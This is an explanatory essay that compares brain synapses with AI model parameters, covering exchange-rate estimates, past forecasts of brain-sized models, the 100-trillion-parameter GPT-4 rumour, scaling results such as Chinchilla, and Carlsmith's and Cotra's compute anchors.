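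Complex neurons may help a network get more out of each connection. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from leaky memory neurons and divided a fixed number of parameters in different ways. On both tasks, one of which was predicting Wikipedia text character by character, networks with a moderate number of moderately complex neurons did better than networks with many simple neurons or a few very complex ones. When they quadrupled the parameters on the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Performance also kept improving after pairs of neurons had several connections, which supports the view that duplicate synapses can be useful.

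These experiments make it harder to assume that a brain's dendrites add nothing. They don't show how many parameters one synapse is worth, because the networks were far smaller than commercial language models and the experiments only compared designs of the same family.

### How the parameters of a model differ

Layers in AI models are usually dense, meaning that every input connects to every output, and a weight's position in the matrix determines which two units it joins. Brains are sparse: a cortical neuron has perhaps 10,000 synapses but could in principle connect to any of billions of other neurons. Synapses also grow and disappear, so the choice of partners can itself store information.

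*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives an upper bound of log₂ n bits for a synapse that can form in any of n places. If an axon has 1,000 possible partners, a connection to one of them would store 10 bits. Bartol and colleagues estimate that the strength of a synapse stores about half as much, so the two together would store nearly 15 bits. Reaching the bound would require direct access to every synapse, but a brain has to retrieve the information through the activity of its neurons, which recovers less. Beniaguev describes the wiring of cortical circuits as rather restricted, so many of the possible partners may not be real options.

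Models can also reuse weights in ways that a brain can't. A network for recognising images may detect edges by applying one filter of 25 weights at 10,000 positions in the picture. The visual cortex needs separate synapses for each position, so the same job would take 250,000 synapses, an exchange rate of 0.0001 parameters per synapse. Language models apply the same weights to every piece of a text, but this gives them a smaller advantage, because a person reading a sentence also uses the same synapses on one word after another. Reuse lowers the exchange rate mainly where the brain does the same thing in many places at once, as in vision and touch.

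The last difference is numerical precision. A computer can store a parameter in 16 bits (65,536 possible values), 8 bits (256 values) or 4 bits (16 values). Developers commonly train models at 16 bits, then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory when running them. Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, and careful rounding to 4 bits often reduces it only slightly more. The 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and colleagues reported fall between 4 and 8 bits, so a synapse may be about as finely graded as a rounded weight.

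Training needs finer steps because each correction is tiny. If stored values are 0.1 apart, a correction of 0.001 disappears in rounding, although a hundred such corrections should add up to a full step. A brain has the same problem because it never stops learning. Bartol and colleagues suggest that an enzyme in the spine, CaMKII, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours before the spine changes size. This running total would be extra storage that can't be measured from the spine's size.

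### The comparison in bytes

Information gives one way to calculate an exchange rate. The neocortex alone has roughly 150 trillion synapses. At 4.7 bits each, they could store

150 trillion × 4.7 bits = 705 trillion bits = 88 trillion bytes, or 88 terabytes

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte. The synapses outnumber its parameters 150 to one, but at 4.7 bits per synapse, they would take up 88 times as much storage. By this measure, each synapse counts as 4.7 ÷ 8, or 0.59, parameters.

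The press release claims "at least a petabyte" for the brain, more than eleven times as much. It explains this by saying the study raised conservative estimates by a factor of 10, but the tenfold increase it describes is in the number of synapse sizes, which adds only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per synapse. The release puts the older estimates at 1 to 2 bits, so 4.7 bits is about two to five times as much. Storing a petabyte at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7 quadrillion synapses, far more than any plausible total for an adult.

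A popular convention gives a figure closer to 88 terabytes. AI Impacts (2015) puts the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes, which it describes as the common view among computational neuroscientists, and traces the method to counting one byte per synapse. At that rate, its own synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes. One byte is 8 bits, more than any of the estimates from spine sizes.

The exchange rate changes with both the estimate for the synapse and the precision of the model:

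| Bits per synapse | Storage in 150 trillion synapses | Rate against 16-bit parameters | Rate against 8-bit parameters | Rate against 4-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two states) | 19 TB | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2.7 | 51 TB | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 4.1 | 77 TB | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 4.7 | 88 TB | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.2 |

The 4-bit column gives the fairest comparison. If a model works almost as well after its parameters are rounded from 16 bits to 4, most of the original bits held nothing important, so counting all 16 overstates how much information the model stores. At 4 bits per parameter, a synapse's strength is worth between 0.25 and 1.2 parameters. The figure would be higher if synapses also store information in their choice of partners or in a second learned property, such as the neck of the spine, and lower if some synapses are duplicates or unlearned.

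### What the exchange rate does to the anchors

The table applies three exchange rates to the usual round totals and to the better-supported totals of 300 billion synapses for a mouse and 200 trillion for a human:

| Parameters per synapse | Mouse, usual total | Mouse, 300 billion | Human, usual total | Human, 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 billion | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
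| 1 | 1 trillion | 300 billion | 100 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 3 trillion | 1 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion |

Each anchor is 100 times larger in the bottom row than in the top row. If the largest models grew tenfold every two years, they would reach the bottom-row anchor four years after the top-row one. With the better-supported totals, a human brain at 0.1 parameters per synapse corresponds to only about seven times as many parameters as a mouse brain at 10 parameters per synapse.

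A rate of 0.1 parameters per synapse would fit a brain in which most synapses have two states and many are duplicates. A rate of 10 would require several separately learned numbers per synapse, or dendrites whose useful complexity differs from one neuron to the next. The evidence from spine sizes makes rates somewhat below one more likely than rates near 10, at least for storage. A forecaster interested in ability needs different evidence. *Parameter vs Synapse?* suggests asking how many parameters a trained network needs to do what a human retina does, which would avoid the question of how many bits a synapse stores. The answer would depend on how much the network reused its weights, and it might not apply to parts of the brain that do other things.

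The number of parameters per synapse may differ between mice and humans. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that, at every depth tested, networks of the same width copied a simulated human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex less accurately than they copied its rat counterpart. Human neurons of this type have larger, more branched dendrites and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. If rodent neurons in general are simpler in this way, using the same rate for both species would make the human parameter estimate too low relative to the mouse estimate.

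## Forecasts of brain-sized models and how they turned out

Most forecasts of parameter parity count each synapse as one parameter instead of estimating how many parameters a synapse is worth. The forecaster then only has to predict when the largest AI model will have 10¹² or 10¹⁴ parameters, usually by starting from the largest known model and assuming that the record will keep rising at its past rate.

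### Extending a trend

If P₁ and P₂ are the sizes of two record models and *t* is the number of years between them, the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year is

g = log₁₀(P₂ ÷ P₁) ÷ t

and the time from the second model until the record reaches a target size T is

years to go = log₁₀(T ÷ P₂) ÷ g

GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI published in February 2019 and May 2020, were the two models that made a brain-sized system look close. Cerebras (2021), a maker of AI chips, listed GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 175 billion on a slide for a chip conference. That is a 117-fold increase, or 2.07 orders of magnitude, in 1.25 years, so *g* is 1.65 orders of magnitude per year. The usual mouse figure, a trillion, is 0.76 orders above GPT-3, and on this trend models would reach it in five and a half months, in late 2020. The Danish total for the human neocortex,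 rounded to 150 trillion, is 2.93 orders above GPT-3, and models would reach it in 21 months, in early 2022.

Measuring growth from GPT-3 to 2026 gives a very different answer. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Parameter counts grew by 0.76 orders of magnitude in 6.4 years, or 0.12 per year. At that rate, models would reach 150 trillion parameters in 2045.

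Mistral Large 4 is not the largest model of 2026, though. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July, and in the launch post Kimi (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. With that as the endpoint, growth since GPT-3 is 0.20 orders per year and the date moves forward by ten years:

| Trend | Orders of magnitude per year | Reaches 100 trillion | Reaches 150 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
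| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.65 | early 2022 | early 2022 |
| Thousandfold in three years, up to 1 trillion in August 2021 | 1.0 | 2023 | 2023 |
| GPT-3 to Mistral Large 4 | 0.12 | 2043 | 2045 |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 0.20 | 2034 | 2035 |
| 1 trillion in August 2021 to Kimi K3 | 0.09 | 2043 | 2045 |

The second row gives the trend as Cerebras described it in August 2021, when the company put the largest models at a trillion parameters. The last row starts from the same figure. It is probably the fairest of the slow trends because it compares one record with another, and it shows that the record has less than tripled in five years.

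Extrapolating from two points is reliable only if there is reason to expect the trend to continue. Between 2018 and 2021, the cost of training a model rose from very little to millions of dollars, and nobody can repeat that step every year. The largest models have also grown more slowly since 2020 than the tenfold every two years used as an illustration in earlier sections. At 0.20 orders of magnitude per year, a tenfold increase takes five years, so a twofold error in a synapse total shifts the date of parity by a year and a half instead of seven months. The assumed number of parameters per synapse matters even more. On the Kimi K3 trend, models match a human brain of 200 trillion synapses in 2030 at 0.1 parameters per synapse and in 2041 at 10.

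### The 100-trillion-parameter model

On 24 August 2021, Cerebras announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. Cerebras (2021) estimated that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and described parameters as "synapse equivalents". It claimed that one of its computers, the size of a dormitory refrigerator, could support a model with 120 trillion parameters, while the largest existing hardware clusters were at about 1 percent of human brain scale.

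Cerebras's claim was about memory. The parameters of a large model normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic, so a bigger model needs more chips. Cerebras kept the parameters in a separate store and streamed them to its chip one layer at a time, then streamed the corrections back during training. The largest version of the store held 2.4 petabytes, or 20 bytes for each of 120 trillion parameters. A 16-bit parameter takes only 2 bytes, but training usually keeps several other numbers for each parameter, such as a running average of its recent corrections.

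Cerebras's system had room for 120 trillion parameters, but the company had not trained a model with it. "We built it with synthetic parameters," Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, told Wired, adding that no model of that size existed to train (Knight, 2021, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*). Knight also notes that Cerebras had published no benchmark results, and cites an analyst who thought the chip's real speed, efficiency and cost were still unclear.

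Cerebras's own models stayed small. In June 2022 the company claimed a record for the largest model trained on a single device, at 20 billion parameters. Willison's *Cerebras-GPT* describes a family of seven language models that the company released in March 2023, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest is about 9,000 times smaller than the advertised limit of 120 trillion. Cerebras sells hardware, so the size of its own models doesn't show that the hardware couldn't have held larger ones, but no customer has announced a model near that limit either.

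Feldman also started a rumour in the interview by telling Knight that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have about 100 trillion parameters and to be several years away. Cerebras was using the same figure that week for the number of synapses in a human brain, and the two may be connected.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* describes what happened next. Its writer, who runs the newsletter, holds himself partly responsible. In September 2021 he published an article whose headline said GPT-4 "will have" 100 trillion parameters, omitting the "about" in Feldman's estimate. It drew 100,000 views, mostly from search engines. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, denied the figure at an online meetup and asked the audience not to repeat what he had told them, but some did. The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need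 far more computing power, and that Altman expected progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning.

The newsletter writer published a correction in April 2022 and added a warning to the original article, but the rumour spread most widely months later. Charts with a small dot for GPT-3 and an enormous circle for GPT-4 were already circulating, and they reached far more people after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of them had 5 million views in total. In January 2023 Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in an interview reported by Futurism. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* describes a parody of the chart that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted the same month.

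OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without giving its size. The best-known outside estimate, from the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, is more than 1 trillion parameters, with only some in use at any time. SemiAnalysis argues that only some are in use because eight of the best chips then available could not run a trillion-parameter model at 33 words or word pieces per second if every parameter took part, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips. If the estimate is about right, Feldman's number was up to a hundred times too high. Altman's 2021 description was also off in that case, since GPT-4 would be at least six times the size of GPT-3, although OpenAI's plans may have changed after he gave it.

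A month after the release, Altman predicted that the era of ever larger models was ending. Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune that he expected to improve them "in other ways".

### How large models are now

Only models whose makers let anyone download the parameters have sizes that outsiders can check. Nearly all the large ones are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many alternative blocks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small part of the network called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. These models therefore have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token:

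| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5% |

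The figures for the first Kimi model come from its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for the two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) gives the figures for Ergo, which came out in December. The 104 billion for Kimi K3 comes from Kimi's model card, which also states that each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, or under 2 percent. Some parts of the network, such as the layers that relate tokens to one another, process every token.

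Kimi K3 is probably still the largest open model. Its parameter count is about 3 percent of the usual figure for synapses in a human brain, and 1.4 percent of the better-supported figure of 200 trillion. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a post on the blog Simple Heart whose author disclaims expertise in AI engineering, says the number of parameters in AI models is "getting close" to the brain's few hundred trillion synapses. No published model size supports that. A closed model could be larger than Kimi K3, but it would have to be about a hundred times larger for the claim to be true.

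Every model in the table uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020, so the trend in active parameters among published models is downward and never reaches the synapse count of a mouse or human brain. Total parameters are the better counterpart of a synapse count, since both include connections that are idle at a given moment, and most neurons in a brain are quiet most of the time. But doubling the number of experts in a model doubles the parameters and memory of those layers while adding hardly any arithmetic per token, so the growth in total parameters from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 is less impressive than it looks.

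### Why size stopped tracking ability

In 2021 it was reasonable to treat a model's number of parameters as a measure of its ability. In the Cerebras press release, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory said of language models that "the more parameters, the better the results". Based on a 2020 analysis, OpenAI had recommended using most of any additional computing power to make models larger, and relatively little to train them on more text.

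In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing power. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. They found that parameters and tokens should increase in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

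They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, did better on most of the tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and professional subjects. Like Gopher, GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

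This result changed how much computing power a larger model was expected to need. If tokens have to grow in step with parameters, the computing power needed for training grows with the square of the model's size, so a model 10 times larger needs 10 times as many tokens and 100 times as much computing power. A 100-trillion-parameter model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, with all parameters active, would need 2 quadrillion tokens, which is 60 times what DeepSeek used for its largest model, and about 2 million times Chinchilla's computing power. A mixture-of-experts design would need far less computing power because it computes with only the active parameters, but the training text would still have to be found.

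Developers have since found several ways to improve a model without making it larger. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek trained separate specialists this way for mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Moonshot AI did something similar for Kimi K2, using real and simulated tools. Stanciuc reports that Mistral raised the coding and cyber defence scores of Mistral Large 4 with three more weeks of training before releasing the weights.

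Another way is to let a model write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which trades time for size. The two DeepSeek models are a good test of this because they share a design and were trained on almost the same amount of text, but one has 5.6 times as many parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller model does about as well as the larger one on reasoning tests when it can write out a longer chain of steps. It is still worse at recalling facts and at the hardest tasks that require many actions in a row. Before any additional training, the smaller model beat DeepSeek's previous base model, which had 671 billion parameters, on most tests.

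These are the company's own measurements, but they fit the rest of the evidence. Size still helps when everything else is equal, particularly with knowledge. But models from different years differ in so many other ways that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. Moonshot AI estimates that design, data and training recipe made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability, a gain that parameter counts don't reflect.

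### Many synapses, little data

Brains also learn from far less text per synapse than models trained near Chinchilla's ratio get per parameter. A person who read 250 words a minute nonstop for 80 years would read 10.5 billion words, or about one word for every 19,000 of the brain's 200 trillion synapses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Counting each token as a word, the model got nearly 400,000 times as much text per parameter as the person would get per synapse.

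People learn from much more than text, and counting vision changes the comparison. A 2022 calculation used 60 images a second over 80 years and arrived at 2.5 billion images, but that is the number of seconds in 80 years. The correct product is 150 billion, or 100 billion for someone who sleeps eight hours a night. If each image counted as 300 tokens, a lifetime of seeing would come to 30 trillion tokens, almost the same as DeepSeek's training text. Most of those images are nearly identical to the one before, so they contain far less information than that total suggests, though nobody knows how much less. The brain clearly has little text per synapse, but whether it has little data per synapse overall depends on how much information vision provides.

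One explanation for the difference is that a network with far more connections than a task requires can learn it from fewer examples. Training searches for a combination of connections that performs the task, and a larger network contains more candidate combinations from the start. On this view, a small network trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can end up with the same ability. An animal can't speed up its experience, but it can grow more synapses. For a company, copying more text is far cheaper than running a network a hundred times larger. This would explain why animals rely more on extra connections and companies more on extra training data.

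Another explanation is that brains learn more from each example. Animals choose what to look at and try things to see what happens, while a language model receives whatever text comes next. Natural selection has also strongly favored learning from few examples, whereas AI developers had little reason to work on it while text was plentiful. Brain size gives some support to this explanation. Large and small mammals see and hear for similar numbers of hours, yet the visual and auditory parts of primate brains kept growing as primates evolved, which would be wasteful if a shortage of data limited what more neurons could learn.

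Both explanations weaken the case for treating a parameter count equal to the brain's synapse count as a milestone. If ability depends on both size and training, there is no reason to expect two systems with equal numbers of connections but such different amounts of data to be equally capable.

### Whether 100 trillion is too many or too few

Arguments that 100 trillion is far too many usually start by dividing the brain into regions. The 2022 calculation above assumes that the human cortex has 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which it counts as 16 trillion parameters. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are important for language, take up about 6 percent of the cortex, and the calculation assigns them 400 to 700 billion parameters. The largest language models of the time had 280 to 540 billion parameters and were already good at language, so one synapse seemed equivalent to about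 one parameter. Adding the other regions and about a trillion parameters for the cerebellum gave 10 to 30 trillion for the whole brain. On the Kimi K3 trend, models will reach that size between 2029 and 2031.

The weak point is the assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron. This is the low end of a range of 1,000 to 10,000 for the cortex's main type of neuron, chosen because other neurons probably have fewer. But the cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex has 9,300 detected synapses per neuron, counting neurons of all types. At 10,000 synapses per neuron, the cortex would have about 160 trillion synapses and the language areas 4 to 7 trillion. The apparent match with the language models of 2022 would then disappear, unless each synapse is worth only a tenth of a parameter. The original inputs also give 960 billion parameters, not 400 to 700 billion, because 6 percent of 16 billion neurons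 is 960 million, each with 1,000 synapses.

The same calculation does worse for the senses. It gives 0.7 to 1 trillion parameters for hearing, but a speech recognition network released in 2022 came close to human accuracy with little more than a billion. Recognising speech is only a small part of what the auditory cortex does, however. For vision, the calculation gives 3 to 5 trillion, three or four orders of magnitude more than the best image models had at the time. In Kimi K3, the part of the network that turns images into tokens has 401 million parameters, although the rest of the model then works on those tokens too. Image models reuse weights, so one would expect them to need fewer parameters than the brain has synapses for vision.

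A simpler argument is based on what models already do. Kimi K3 has a seventieth as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. According to its model card, it scores 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its maker ranks it just behind the best closed models overall. Some AI commentators had already concluded in 2023 that a model parameter does 10 to 100 times as much as a synapse, provided the model trains on far more text than anyone could read. The usual reply is that the brain's synapses also let a person walk, see, plan a day and remember last week, and that the share of the brain doing what a language model does may be small. This reply doesn't change the parity figure for a whole brain, but it means a model could overtake people at most office work long before reaching it.

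*Why Brains Beat AI* gives three reasons why matching the synapse count would not be enough. Dendrites and chemical signals do things that no AI model copies, the brain keeps rewiring itself while a finished model stays fixed, and human brains evolved to learn from one another. Only the first implies that models are too small, because a model with more parameters could in principle imitate the missing biology. The experiments with simulated neurons suggest that this would take at most a handful of parameters per synapse. The other two are about how a system learns, and a larger model with the same frozen weights would have the same limitation. The third is also less clear than it was, since Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3 using more than 20 copies of itself in parallel to analyse gravitational-wave data.

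The best evidence for larger models comes from comparisons within one family, such as the two DeepSeek models. The larger one knows more facts and copes better with long, difficult tasks, and both gaps persisted when the smaller model got more thinking time. If reliable long-term work or wide knowledge turns out to depend mainly on storage, model sizes will have to keep rising. These comparisons give no particular reason to think that sizes could stop rising at 100 trillion parameters.

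### Testing the mouse yardstick

Nobody can yet compare a human-sized model with a human, but models' parameter counts passed the mouse brain's synapse count years ago. Comparing those models with mice can show whether a model that matches a brain's synapse count also matches its abilities.

Which model counts as mouse-sized depends on the measure used. In early 2023, AI enthusiasts online jokingly measured models in "beepower", with one beepower equal to a billion parameters. A honeybee's mushroom bodies, the part of its brain most often compared to the cortex, have around 140,000 neurons after a correction for overcounting. Multiplying by 7,000 synapses per neuron gives about a billion synapses. The 7,000 is the Danish figure for the human neocortex, applied here to an insect. On this scale GPT-3 has 175 beepower, about the same as a hedgehog, and the human neocortex has 140,000. The same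 method gives the mouse cortex roughly 80 billion synapses, close to the 90 billion in the Blue Brain model.

GPT-3, released in 2020, has more parameters than the mouse cortex has synapses. For the whole mouse brain, one estimate is 300 billion synapses, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly matches with 284 billion parameters. The usual figure is a trillion, about the size of Kimi K2 or Mistral Large 4. The early forecast for the mouse was about right, since the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have reached a trillion parameters in late 2020, and Cerebras put the largest models at that size by August 2021.

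A mouse-sized model's abilities are unrelated to those of a mouse. On DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash with its longest thinking time reasons about as well as GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's leading models from late 2025. It can also write working software, translate between languages and summarise a book, none of which a mouse could be trained to do.

A mouse can run along a branch in the dark, find its way home, recognise an owl's shadow, build a nest and raise young. It learns some things from a single experience, such as avoiding a food that once made it ill, and it keeps learning until it dies. A language model's weights stay fixed after training. The model can use what is in its current input, up to about a million tokens for Kimi K3, but it keeps nothing after the conversation ends unless other software stores notes for it. Kimi K3 also has no body to control, and it scores only 58.5 percent on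 its maker's own test of basic visual skills, PerceptionBench.

Neither list shows that a trillion parameters is too many or too few to match a mouse. Language models have never trained on anything like a mouse's life, so they could fail at what mice do because they lack that experience or because they have too few parameters. Mouse brains evolved for other work, so the fact that mice can't read doesn't show that 300 billion synapses are too few for reading. A real test would be to train networks of various sizes on the same tasks as the animal, with a similar body and senses, and find the smallest one that performs as well. Researchers can do this for single skills, such as recognising an object or moving a simulated limb. Testing everything a mouse does is harder because there is no record of what a mouse sees, smells and does comparable to the trillions of words of human text on the internet.

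## From synapse counts to computing power

Forecasters also use synapse counts to estimate how much arithmetic a brain does. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten of those chips could already match its raw speed. It was still unclear how much computation it would take to train a program that used that speed as well as a brain does.

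### Counting a brain's operations

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task a human brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a charitable funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He compares the question to counting the bricks in the only known bridge over a river. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

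His main method starts from spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

The low and high values are Carlsmith's. The middle values are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and their product matches his best guess of about 10¹⁵.

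The synapse range comes from textbooks, and its upper end is well above the numbers that synapse counts in human tissue support. With 200 trillion synapses, the middle case falls by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, to about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The firing rate is much lower than in some older estimates, which assumed 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second. Direct recordings probably overstate the average, because they tend to pick up the most active cells.

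FLOP per spike contributes most to the spread. Its range covers a factor of 100, as much as the ranges for synapses and firing rate combined. The low value corresponds to a single addition per spike, which changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight. The high value allows for more complicated effects. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, counts 40 FLOP for the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over 20 milliseconds and at least 10 more for learning.

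Both values are based on the assumption that a computer can skip a synapse when no spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond would do 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update might take several FLOP.

The formula also leaves out the calculation that turns a neuron's inputs into a spike. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but if a computer has to redo this calculation every millisecond, the cost can catch up. It depends on how detailed the model of a neuron has to be:

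| Model of a neuron | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model (two equations) | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model (equations for ion channels) | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | about 8,000 | about 10¹⁸ |
| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and uses it as his upper limit, which gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as before. The newer row for the leaky memory neuron is based on an assumption of one FLOP per parameter per millisecond for the 8,000-parameter network that Spieler and colleagues built. If that network is good enough, simulating every neuron in detail would take about ten times the computing power of Carlsmith's upper limit.

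He expects learning to fit within the same range, since most long-term changes in synapses are slow compared with spikes. Other signals, such as those from hormones and glial cells, are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than ordinary spikes, so he does not expect them to add much either. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. Part of his reason for that ceiling is that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits a brain running on 20 watts to roughly 10²² irreversible operations per second.

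Current language models provide a partial check on Carlsmith's estimates. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, and each requires about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. At 33 tokens per second, the model needs 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, slightly less than Carlsmith's low case. It does only part of what a brain does, but his middle case far exceeds the computing power needed for that part.

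### From running a brain to training a model

Training a network takes much more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, was still a draft when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her about it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, counts six anchors in the report.

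The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, which is about a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's low and high cases would give 10²² and 10²⁶. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³, so AI training was already within a factor of ten of the plain lifetime figure in 2020. Cotra set the median for this anchor much higher, at about 10²⁸, to allow for machines learning less efficiently than children.

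The three neural network anchors are based on the assumption that the finished model does about as much computation per second as a brain. A network does a few FLOP per parameter each time it runs, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s corresponds to a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters. The next step is to work out how much training a model of that size needs.

DeepMind's 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives almost the same answer as Cotra's draft. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to run the network and about 4 to calculate the corrections. A model with 300 trillion parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens:

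6 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

Cotra's median for the lowest of these anchors was also about 10³¹. That anchor assumes the model can learn from tasks that take seconds, while the other neural-network anchors assume longer tasks, up to years. If a model gets feedback only after a week of work, one training example takes about 600,000 times as much computation as it would for a one-second task.

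The genome anchor assumes that the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, less than a billion, but is trained for a very long time. The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, on the reasoning that evolution's trial and error needed at most that much computation to produce human intelligence.

Small animals account for most of the evolution anchor because there are so many of them. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the 7,500 synapses of the roundworm *C. elegans* do 7,500 FLOP/s. If 10²¹ such worms were alive at any time for 500 million years, they did about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Today's 8 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, do about as much per second as all those worms, but there have been billions of people for only about two centuries. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened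 With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander agrees that worms did most of the computation but gives a total of 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Because these two rough estimates differ by four orders of magnitude, the total is useful only as a very loose ceiling.

Small animals also provide a test of the approach. If ability depends on computation, an AI system with an insect's computing power should do about as well as the insect at tasks both can learn. In Carlsmith's middle case, the billion synapses in a honeybee's mushroom bodies come to 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, so ResNet-152 uses about as much computation on each picture as the mushroom bodies do in three seconds. Bees can also learn to tell pictures apart, which fits the idea, though this is only one skill.

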